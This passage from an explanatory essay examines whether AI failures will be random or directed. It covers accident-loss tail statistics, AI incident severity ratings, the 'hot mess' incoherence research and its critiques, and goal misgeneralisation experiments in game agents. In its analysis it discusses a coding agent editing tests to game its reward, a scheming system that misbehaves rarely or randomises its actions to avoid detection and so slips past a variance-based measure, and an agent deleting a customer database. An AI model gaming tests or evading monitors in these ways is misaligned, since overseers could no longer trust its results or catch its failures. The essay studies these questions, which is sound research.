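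If Λ is exactly 1, each stage adds the same amount of damage and the tail is thin. If Λ is below 1, each stage adds less damage than the one before, and the total has an upper limit. With Λ at 0.5, for example, the later stages together never add more than the initial damage S₀, however long the accident lasts.

For the predicted losses, the best fit was β = 0.9 and Λ = 1.05. Since −ln 0.9 is about 0.105 and ln 1.05 is about 0.049, μ is about 2.2, which makes a tenfold larger loss roughly 145 times less likely. For the recorded losses, the fit was β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10. That gives μ = 0.54, which makes a tenfold larger loss only about 3.5 times less likely.

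The second figure does not match the 0.7 that the same researchers measured directly. The mismatch is less serious than it looks, because small changes in β and Λ change μ a lot. Combining the ends of the 95% intervals for β and Λ gives a μ of about 0.3 to 0.8 for the recorded losses and about 1.6 to 2.7 for the predictions. The model therefore gives only a rough estimate of the exponent, but it does separate the two curves.

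Sornette and colleagues make the engineers' error sound too small when they describe it as an underestimate of just 5% in β, the probability that a cascade continues. When β rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance that a barrier stops the accident falls by half, from 10% to 5%. Changing β alone, or Λ alone, would have lowered the predicted exponent from 2.2 to about 1.1.

The model also explains how incidents can become rarer while the tail stays the same. Better maintenance reduces the number of initial events, but it changes neither the chance that a barrier holds nor the growth in damage when it fails. Still, a good fit doesn't prove that the accidents were cascades, because other processes also produce power laws. The tail also depends only on the ratio of two logarithms, so many pairs of β and Λ would fit it equally well. A constant β is a crude assumption too, since the walls around a reactor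 and the plan for evacuating a town are unlikely to fail equally often.

### Tails in other fields

Other engineered systems have different tails. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) fitted a power law to the number of customers who lost electricity in American blackouts between 1984 and 2002. In the notation used here, the exponent was about 1.3, so a tenfold larger blackout was about a twentieth as likely. Blackouts are cascades that spread from one overloaded line to the next, but an exponent above 1 still gives them a finite average size. The data could not rule out thinner-tailed distributions.

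Data breaches may be closer to AI failures because they involve software and networks. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per breach, the same as for nuclear losses. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) concluded instead that breach sizes follow a log-normal distribution, whose tail is heavy but eventually falls faster than any power law. The two distributions can be almost identical over the range of past breaches but give very different probabilities for a breach a hundred times larger. Some breaches are thefts, so the data are not purely a record of accidents.

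One road crash can hurt only the people in and around a few vehicles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated 96% of its incidents involving automated vehicles as negligible or minor, and only three as substantial. The limit on harm from a single crash would not apply to a faulty update sent to every car in a fleet.

The nuclear record before 1980 had a thin tail, which is a reason not to treat 0.7 as a constant of complex technology. Even within this one industry, the tail seems to have changed in a few years.

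### Severity in AI incident databases

Ideally, an exponent for AI would come from records of AI incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports. It rates each incident separately for ten types of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

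Most ratings are low. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the 1,498 incidents that were in the tracker on 10 June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of them were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only one incident has ever been rated above negligible for direct environmental damage.

Records with many small events and a few large ones seem to have a heavy tail, but a thin tail would give the same impression. The ratings are ordinal, so a 5 is worse than a 4 by an unstated amount. Suppose that out of 1,000 incidents, 200 rate at least 2 and 10 rate 5, the top level, which makes incidents at level 5 20 times rarer than those at level 2 or above. If level 5 begins at ten times the loss at which level 2 begins, the tail exponent μ is 1.3 and the average loss is finite. If it begins at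 a hundred times that loss, the same ratings give a μ of 0.65 and an infinite average.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the tracker's scale has quantifiable criteria. These would help because statisticians can fit a power law to grouped data if they know where each group begins. The fit would work only within one type of harm, because Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical injury. The top level also has no upper limit, so a disaster a thousand times worse than any before it would still be scored 5.

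The ratings are uncertain. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for all ten types of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but this doesn't make the ratings more certain. From earlier spot checks, Mylius had estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

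Errors like these matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. If the model wrongly gave a 5 for financial harm to 1% of the other incidents, it would add about 15 false catastrophes to the ten on record. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, note that curators often rate the same AI incident differently, and argue for using only the order of severity, not numerical scores. This is sensible for setting priorities among types of harm, but it discards the information needed to estimate a tail exponent.

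Definitions of severity also vary. One older scale in the AI Incident Database rates an incident as severe if a small number of people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were. Near misses help reveal weaknesses, as the nuclear precursor studies show, but a curve that combines them with deaths does not measure either one.

Deciding what counts as one incident is also difficult. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicide or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six entries concerned individual people and three described safety tests. The other three summarised wider patterns, one of them drawing on a statement from OpenAI about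 its users, so most of the estimated conversations probably come from those three. Counting entries would give a single person's case the same weight as a pattern involving thousands of people.

Mengesha and colleagues also point out that databases built on news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and found that the number of reports per incident roughly followed a power law, with a few incidents receiving far more reports than most. This pattern describes press coverage, and would reflect the distribution of harm only if coverage rose in step with damage. A chatbot's embarrassing remark can easily attract more reports than an expensive failure inside a company.

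Many of the tracker's incidents are probably misuse rather than failures. The tracker classes 567 of its 1,498 incidents under malicious actors and 314 under safety, failures and limitations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that incidents with at least moderate harm of several kinds almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, and that malicious actors accounted for a growing share of such incidents over the past five years. An exponent fitted to the whole database would therefore describe a mix of misuse and failures.

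A usable record could be much smaller than these databases. For a power law, the standard error of the exponent μ is about μ divided by the square root of the number of losses. With ten losses and an exponent of 0.7, the error is 0.22, which is too large to tell whether the average is finite. With fifty losses, it is 0.1. Fifty AI failures with reliable dollar losses would therefore be more informative about the tail than 1,500 ratings, provided the fifty came from a source that records every failure above some threshold.

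### What would have to hold for AI

Chance faults, design flaws and human mistakes were enough to produce the heavy tail in nuclear accidents, without any machine that had goals. If AI failures had a similar tail exponent, random or systematic failures alone could cause disasters, and a long run of harmless malfunctions would be poor evidence of safety.

The engineering figures would apply to AI failures only if the damage could grow in stages. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent deletes a customer database. A synchronising tool copies the deletion to the backup, a billing program finds no customers and cancels their contracts, and the customers' own systems stop working. Each step reaches more people than the last, so Λ is greater than 1. If the company keeps an offline backup and nothing else reads the database, the damage ends with the first step. The exponent therefore depends heavily on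 what people connect to the AI system, and could differ greatly between two companies that use the same model.

The ceiling would also have to be far above the losses seen so far. An agent that can reach only one company's server cannot cause losses much larger than what that company and its customers have at stake. The ceiling rises when the same model works for thousands of companies and can fail in all of them at once, as in the case of the misread folder names. It also rises as people give agents control of payments, power grids or weapons.

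Next, the barriers would have to fail about as often as they do at a nuclear plant, but there is little reason to expect β to be the same. A plant has physical containment, trained operators and a regulator, while many AI agents have only a log file that someone may read later. On the other hand, an operator can often restore deleted data within an hour, but nobody can restore a melted core. The triggers also differ. Sornette and Ayoub attribute 95% of nuclear risk to factors outside the plant, whereas an ordinary instruction can cause an AI system to fail.

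The systems would also have to stay similar long enough for past losses to help predict future ones. Most nuclear plants belong to the same generation of designs and run for decades, yet the tail of their loss distribution seems to have changed around 1980. AI developers release new models every few months and give them more to do each time. By the time anyone had recorded fifty large losses, most might have come from models no longer in use.

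Last, the failures would have to be unintended at every stage. Safety assessments for nuclear plants cover only unintentional errors, and the cascade model treats β as a fixed chance that each barrier gives way. In a directed failure, the AI system may look for a way past the barrier. β would then depend on how capable the system is and what it is trying to achieve, and it could not be estimated from any record of accidents.

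## The case that capable AI will fail incoherently

An AI system can get past a series of barriers only if it keeps working towards the same goal. Some researchers doubt that very capable systems will do this reliably. They expect these systems to fail mainly by taking actions that further no goal or that undo one another.

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed this view in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. The essay responds to a well-known argument that AI could cause catastrophe. People build a superintelligent machine with a slightly wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and the machine overthrows governments because power helps it make paperclips. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that intelligence alone would not produce this outcome. The machine would also have to be "supercoherent", meaning that its behaviour fits a single goal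 much better than any person's or institution's does.

Sohl-Dickstein proposed that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. He pointed to humans, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures yet pursue conflicting goals, change them often and sabotage their own plans. He also pointed to the language models of 2023. When they did something unexpected, they were almost never pursuing a clear alternative goal, and a small change in the prompt or the random seed could change what they did.

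### The survey

To test this, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 researchers from neuroscience and machine learning. Four participants listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, with one person taking two roles. No participant ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis. Entries that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence, among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike.

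Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the instructions combined several questions, including how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A person who runs a business and raises a family well might score low on the first and high on the second. Raters may also have called an action incoherent because they could not see its purpose.

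The way companies were chosen for the lists could also have created part of the pattern. A company can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, and a company that is neither is rarely listed. Within such a list, the two qualities can look negatively correlated even if they are unrelated among companies in general.

A further caveat in the essay, which would matter even if the survey were perfect, is that an agent can become less coherent and still become more effective. Its effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently, so if capability rises tenfold while the fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective. Similarly, people are a danger to simple animals even if the raters were right that those animals are more coherent than people.

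Sohl-Dickstein saw one advantage in incoherent failure, since developers would notice it at every stage. A supercoherent system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, might cooperate until its goal conflicted with human interests. The theory also suggests that developers should worry if intelligence and coherence start to rise together.

### Measuring incoherence

In January 2026, Sohl-Dickstein and four co-authors replaced the opinions with measurements. Hägele and colleagues published the work at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

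error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and the right answer is A. In 30 runs, a model picks A 6 times, B 18 times, C 6 times and D never. We can write each answer as a list of four numbers, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between its list and the list for A. This is 0 for A and 2 for any other option, so with 24 wrong answers out of 30, the average error is 1.6.

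The average answer is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0). The bias² is its squared distance from the right answer, 0.8² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 1.04. The variance is the average squared distance of the individual answers from the average answer, which is 0.56. The two add up to 1.6, so error-incoherence is 0.56/1.6 = 0.35. If the model had picked B all 30 times, error-incoherence would be 0. If it had picked A 6 times and each of the others 8 times, its accuracy would be the same but error-incoherence would be 0.47.

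This squared-error version is called the Brier score. Hägele and colleagues use a different version for their main multiple-choice results, based on KL divergence, a logarithmic measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. That version gives about 0.5 for the 30 answers in the example. For a set of questions, both versions divide the total variance by the total error, so questions with larger errors count for more.

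Statisticians usually apply this decomposition to a model retrained many times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied only how they ran it. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, they gave the model ten different sets of worked examples before each question and sampled three answers with each set. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt. If one set of examples always leads the model to the same mistake, the mistake is systematic, but the measure can count it as variance.

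### Longer reasoning

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were at or near the frontier in the summer of 2025, and Qwen3, a family of openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. All can write out their reasoning before they answer. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. In SWE-bench, the models worked as agents to repair real software, and the researchers scored them by which of the software's tests passed afterwards. A fourth benchmark had questions about matters such as self-preservation, with one answer labelled as safe. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question or task. A check with 100 samples showed that 30 were enough for stable averages across a benchmark, though not for each question separately.

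For every frontier model and every type of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions an agent took, although the slopes differed. On SWE-bench, for example, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), a later study of different systems, likewise noted that an agent that completes a task on a computer once may fail when it repeats the identical task.

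Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the runs with longer reasoning.

A critic of the paper, writing after the main critique discussed below, offered another explanation for this result. A short chain of plausible reasoning may reach only one or two of the options, while a long chain can reach more. The extra variety would then come from the question, regardless of which model answered it. Cause and effect could also be reversed, if a run that happens to start in confusion takes longer and ends less predictably.

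In one experiment, the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, using the reasoning budgets that model providers let users choose. Larger budgets slightly *reduced* error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So although long reasoning on a question is a good sign that a model's mistakes will be inconsistent, there is little evidence that making a model reason longer causes the inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets may help models go back and correct their errors.

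*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the trend. An agent may read an instruction and lose track of it after thousands of words of other work. It may also fail to look up information it needs, or have all the information and still make the wrong choice. The post predicts that lost instructions cause most of the incoherence in long runs. It suggests testing this by repeating the instruction just before the decision to see if the mistake disappears, but reports no results. If the prediction is right, many long-run failures have an ordinary engineering cause, and better handling of long texts could remove them.

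### Larger models

The results for model size are more mixed. Hägele and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer mistakes in every group. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe the rise as noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence trended upwards with size in the Gemma 3 family but not in the Llama 3 family.

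Error-incoherence can rise even while variance falls. Suppose a model's bias² and variance are both 0.5, and each tenfold increase in size divides bias² by four but variance only by two. After one increase, variance is 0.25 and total error is 0.375, so error-incoherence has risen from 0.5 to 0.67. After a second, error-incoherence is 0.8, although variance is a quarter of its original value. Hägele and colleagues found this kind of pattern on the hardest questions, where bias fell at about the same rate as on the easier ones but variance fell more slowly.

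They also built a toy system with an exactly known intended goal. They took a simple mathematical function of four variables with a single lowest point, and used an ordinary optimisation program to generate 20,000 paths towards that point in small steps. They then trained small language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the next step. In the test, each model used its own predictions to take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions.

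As models got larger, they ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If the same holds for much larger systems, a very capable but imperfect AI would usually fail by pursuing the right objective unreliably.

However, variance means something different in this experiment because it came from the different starting positions. The models always chose their most probable output, so a model would take the same path every time it started from the same position. A mistake that recurs whenever the model returns to a starting position is systematic, so the experiment provides little evidence about random failures.

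### Averaging

Averaging several answers is the most direct way to reduce variance. Averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* but leaves the bias unchanged, because the expected answer stays the same. In the worked example, averaging four answers would reduce the variance from 0.56 to 0.14 and error-incoherence from 0.35 to 0.12. The total error would fall only from 1.6 to 1.18, because the bias² of 1.04 would remain.

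Hägele and colleagues confirmed the 1/*E* relationship by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. They caution that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't return to the earlier state and try again.

### Why incoherence might persist

Hägele and colleagues give two reasons to expect incoherence in more capable systems, but say they tested neither. The simpler one is that small errors accumulate. If an agent has a 1% chance of an uncorrected slip at each step, it has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 steps without one. More capable agents will take on longer tasks, so they will have more chances to drift unless something corrects them.

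The other reason is that a language model is a *dynamical system*, one whose next state depends on its current state and partly on chance, and very few such systems steadily optimise a fixed goal. The paper calls the set of those that do "measure zero", meaning that a system picked at random has zero probability of being one. A developer has to train a model both to optimise at all and to aim at the right thing, and it is unclear which of these will prove more robust.

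This second argument is weak on its own. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), the most detailed early critique, includes a reply written by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that systems that write grammatical English are also measure zero, yet training produces them routinely. Sohl-Dickstein, responding to the critique, accepted this and said it was the point, since developers have to work hard for every useful property. But if that is true of every useful property, the argument gives no reason to think that steady pursuit of a goal is harder to train than the right goal.

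RobertM also objected that AI companies are already working hard to build systems that solve hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this work reduces the total error but does not meaningfully push the remaining error toward either bias or variance. That seems mostly right, because a consistent mistake would stop an agent from finishing a long task just as surely as repeated random ones would.

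### When the training goal is wrong

Hägele and colleagues set an important limit on their own conclusion. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first part is the model's average deviation from the objective it was trained on, which would include any goal misgeneralisation. The second is the gap between that objective and the one its developers intended. This gap was negligible in these experiments because the exam questions had undisputed answers.

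Developers often have to train models on scores that only partly match what they want. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever all the tests pass, and the agent can edit the tests. As the agent becomes more capable, it gets better at earning the reward, so its variance and bias_mesa both shrink. The gap between passing the tests and writing good software (bias_spec) doesn't shrink, and eventually makes up nearly all of the error. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias_spec would dominate in such settings, and conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals has become relatively more important.

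The hot mess theory predicts that capable AI is unlikely to pursue goals that nobody trained it to pursue. It does not predict this for harmful goals that developers reward by mistake, and an AI that pursued such a goal would be failing in a directed way.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

RobertM's main complaint is that the paper's measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A very capable model that made almost no errors would score as highly incoherent if those few errors were mostly variance. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score as perfectly coherent. Neither score is a reason to be more or less worried about the model.

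Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but not about the capable one. If the capable model's errors are nearly all variance, a goal it pursues against its training will probably change from one run to the next, which makes a sustained plan less likely. Another of the paper's researchers, replying under RobertM's post, conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The paper's current version uses "error-incoherence" in places where the abstract RobertM quoted had "incoherence".

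The two sides also disagreed about model size. RobertM argued that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments, and noted that for Gemma 3 error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the result depends on how one weighs the experiments, since intelligence and incoherence rose together in two of the three settings and only the language models gave mixed results. But those two settings were the opinion survey and the toy optimiser. RobertM's reading is closer to the evidence because only the third setting used real language models.

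RobertM's third objection concerns the toy optimiser, where the smaller models had more bias because they lost the correct path after a while and got stuck. Bias caused by inability isn't evidence of whether a model would pursue a wrong goal if it were able to. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction unclear, and replied that trends measured in small systems have often continued in large ones, which makes them a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments are. This is a fair defence of using small models in general, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a trend in how fast models stop getting lost can continue for a long time without becoming a trend in which goals they pursue.

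In the same response, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the paper's blog post, calling them sloppy, and said the team had already revised it to address some of the criticisms. The team had originally written that variance "dominates on complex tasks" and that greater scale does not imply "supercoherence". In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error-incoherence, and call the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence their most robust finding. They also added a warning that their method cannot measure hidden or open-ended goals well. They kept their example of a future accident, in which an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

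### Rare acts count as variance

A short calculation shows why error-incoherence cannot separate random failures from directed ones. Suppose a system performs some unwanted act with probability *p* on each run. Score a run 1 if the act occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so the target is 0. The squared error is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which makes the average error *p*. The average score is also *p*, so its squared distance from the target is *p*². This gives

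error = *p*, bias² = *p*², variance = *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*)/*p* = 1 − *p*

The formula does not include the purpose of the act. If the disk-cleaning agent deletes the customer database as a shortcut in three runs out of 200, *p* is 0.015 and error-incoherence is 0.985, so the measure attributes 98.5% of the error to variance. An agent that garbles the path by chance equally often gets the same score. An agent that takes the shortcut every time scores 0, and so does one that misreads the folder's name every time.

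Error-incoherence is exactly 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of failure, for two of the paper's measures. These are the Brier score on two-option questions, if each run ends in a single choice, and the SWE-bench measure for a single software test, which either passes or fails. On questions with more than two options, error-incoherence is at least 1 − *p*, and equals 1 − *p* when all the wrong runs choose the same option. For a set of software tests with different failure probabilities, it is 1 − Σ*p*²/Σ*p*, which is close to 1 if every failure is rare.

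The KL version, which the paper uses for its main multiple-choice results, is even less sensitive to purpose. If there are two options and the model makes the unwanted choice in a fraction *p* of runs, error-incoherence is close to 1 when *p* is below half and about (1 − *p*)/*p* when it is above half. This calculation doesn't apply directly when a model gives a probability for each option, as the frontier models did for the main GPQA results, or to the toy optimiser, which has no single unwanted act. It also doesn't apply to the free-text safety answers, for which the paper measures only variance.

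RobertM complained that the paper "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer fits easily on the bias side, because it consistently causes an outcome people don't want. That is true of a schemer that acts in nearly every run. But one that acts in 1% of runs would score 0.99 on incoherence, and one that behaves well throughout a test would make no errors to divide into bias and variance.

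A purposeful system may also have good reason to vary its behaviour. A commenter under RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is partly random, because opponents can exploit a predictable player. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors, for example, would choose among the three moves at random, each with equal probability. A system trying to avoid detection might likewise do better by varying when and how it acts.

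A high variance share is still useful to know about, whatever the cause. If a directed act occurs independently in 1.5% of runs, requiring two out of three runs to agree reduces its chance to about 0.07%. Sohl-Dickstein's point about sustained plans also has some force, because a plan that depends on five separate runs, each with an independent 1.5% chance of doing its part, would succeed less than once in a billion attempts. This protection disappears if a single run can do irreversible harm or leave instructions for the next. The calculation also applies to several AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, which involved acts that the same system did not perform every time.

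### Later measurements

The most thorough reply since the summer of 2026 came in October, when Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the hot mess data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They found that the KL version of the measure averages answers in a way that puts nearly all the weight on the most common one. When that answer is right, the bias vanishes, so the measure counts every mistake as variance.

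They showed this by using the paper's own code to score sets of nine invented answers. The table adds Brier scores for the same answers.

| Nine answers, where A is right | Error-incoherence, KL version (Graham and colleagues) | Error-incoherence, Brier version |
|---|---|---|
| 8 A, 1 B | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 A, 8 B | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 A, 3 B, 2 C | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 A, 3 B, 3 C | 0.940 | 0.50 |

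Under KL, a model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than one that guesses. Switching to Brier narrows the gap but does not close it.

The same feature affects comparisons between large and small models. Graham and colleagues show that the KL score for a set of questions is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. A weak model might always get 50 out of 100 questions wrong and get the other 50 right 80% of the time. Of every 100 answers, 10 would differ from its usual answer and 60 would be wrong, for a score of about 0.17. A stronger model might always get 10 questions wrong and get the other 90 right 90% of the time. Then 9 answers would differ and 19 would be wrong, for a score of about 0.47. The stronger model's score is almost three times as high, even though it changes its answer slightly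 less often.

To see whether this matters in practice, Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. One was how often two answers to the same question disagree, and another was how often a model fails a question that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family, but error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of the three families. The four measures also fell on GPQA.

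These results are compatible with the original arithmetic, since Hägele and colleagues had said that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence. Larger models can contradict themselves less often even while inconsistency accounts for more of the few mistakes they still make on hard questions. But the theory began as a claim that more intelligent agents are less coherent, and the four other measures suggest the opposite.

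Graham and colleagues also argued that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options. The original paper illustrates incoherence with a question about disconnection, on which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run. A model with no settled preference could switch in the same way. They therefore ran a new test with 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously better answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another AI model sorted the answers into incompatible positions.

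Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, took an average of 1.06 positions per question. Individual models took the same position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues caution that they designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions, so a good score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. The questions were also short, and most of the models that can reason at length did so only briefly or not at all, so the test provides almost no evidence about long tasks, where the hot mess findings are strongest.

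Models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave were much less consistent. One was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which earlier researchers had found to behave badly in many other ways. It took the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question, and gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was. It had also become worse at mathematics, so lost ability may explain part of the inconsistency, but other models in the group contradicted themselves without losing ability. This gives the hot mess view some support, because the training made the models behave badly without giving them a stable bad character. Such narrow training is unusual, though, and mixing in ordinary examples restored normal consistency in the two models where researchers tried it.

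Researchers have also studied whether models' preferences are consistent, which is closer to what people usually mean by coherent goals. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether a model's preference for an option grows each time the option improves. Across 16 models, the preference did so without exception in an average of only 58.1% of comparisons. The largest model in the GPT-5.4 family was not the most consistent, and some small models did about as well as much more capable ones. These results support neither an earlier study's claim that preferences become more coherent with scale nor the opposite claim.

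Some recent evidence suggests that certain errors become more uniform as models improve. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) examined questions where the majority vote among a model's own answers was wrong. The wrong answers clustered on particular options more than chance would predict, and more strongly in larger models and reasoning models. Selecting questions that the majority gets wrong guarantees some bias, so this result is compatible with high variance on other questions. But the clustering does make voting least useful on the questions where strong models most need improvement. It is not evidence that the models were pursuing a goal, because a shared wrong answer can come from a fixed misconception just as easily.

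## The case that capable AI will pursue wrong goals

Researchers who expect directed failures worry more about training that appears to succeed than about shared misconceptions. Such training gives a system the abilities its developers wanted, but also a goal they didn't intend.

The argument starts from how developers train AI systems. The system attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends only on what the system does. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training task, they earn the same score, and training can produce either one.

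Suppose a company trains the disk-cleaning agent on thousands of practice servers. The agent earns points for meeting a space target and loses points for deleting anything that people still need. On every practice server, the largest folders hold old logs, and deleting them frees enough space to meet the target. An agent that aims to free space without losing useful data deletes those folders, and so does an agent that aims to free space with as few commands as possible. Both get full marks. But on a customer's server where the largest folder is a live database, an agent with the second goal would delete it. That agent can still list folders, compare their sizes and change permissions, but it uses these skills to pursue the wrong goal.

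This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen even if the developers' score is exactly right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing, and notes that one system can have both problems.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose two conditions for a capable system to pursue the wrong goal. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that work in new situations, and there must be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one during training but diverges from it later. Real tasks usually meet both conditions, but a system may still not learn the proxy. Whether it does depends largely on which solutions the training method tends to find first. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have an advantage when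 they are simpler than the intended goal or bring more frequent rewards. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

### Experiments with game agents

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in agents that learned video games by trial and error. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent was still good at getting past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

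An agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident, so the results need a baseline. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. The normally trained agent got it only 3.63 percentage points more often, and that advantage may have come from skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added examples from other kinds of training. The table gives some results from both groups.

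| Experiment | What training rewarded | What the researchers changed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze (Langosco and colleagues) | Reaching cheese, always in the top right corner | Placed the cheese at random | Went to the top right corner |
| Coloured shapes (Langosco and colleagues) | Reaching a yellow line | Offered a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
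| Keys and chests (Langosco and colleagues) | Opening chests, when keys were scarce | Made keys plentiful | Collected every key before opening the last chest |
| Apples and monsters (Shah and colleagues) | Collecting apples and avoiding monsters, in games of 25 steps | Extended the games to 200 steps | Kept favouring shields after destroying the monsters |
| Coloured spheres (Shah and colleagues) | Visiting spheres in the right order, often beside an expert guide | Used a guide that took the wrong order | Followed the guide |

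The sphere agent came from an existing project, so nobody had designed it to fail. It followed the bad guide even though it could observe the points it was losing, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That was a failure of ability, and the agent lost very few points from it.

In another of these experiments, an agent earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always raised its score. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to hold back. The agent's own growing skill, rather than a change anyone made to the environment, caused the goal of chopping quickly to conflict with the goal of earning points.

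More varied training can prevent these failures. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. A little variety is not always enough, though. The maze agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large area. Developers also have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and any of them could matter later.

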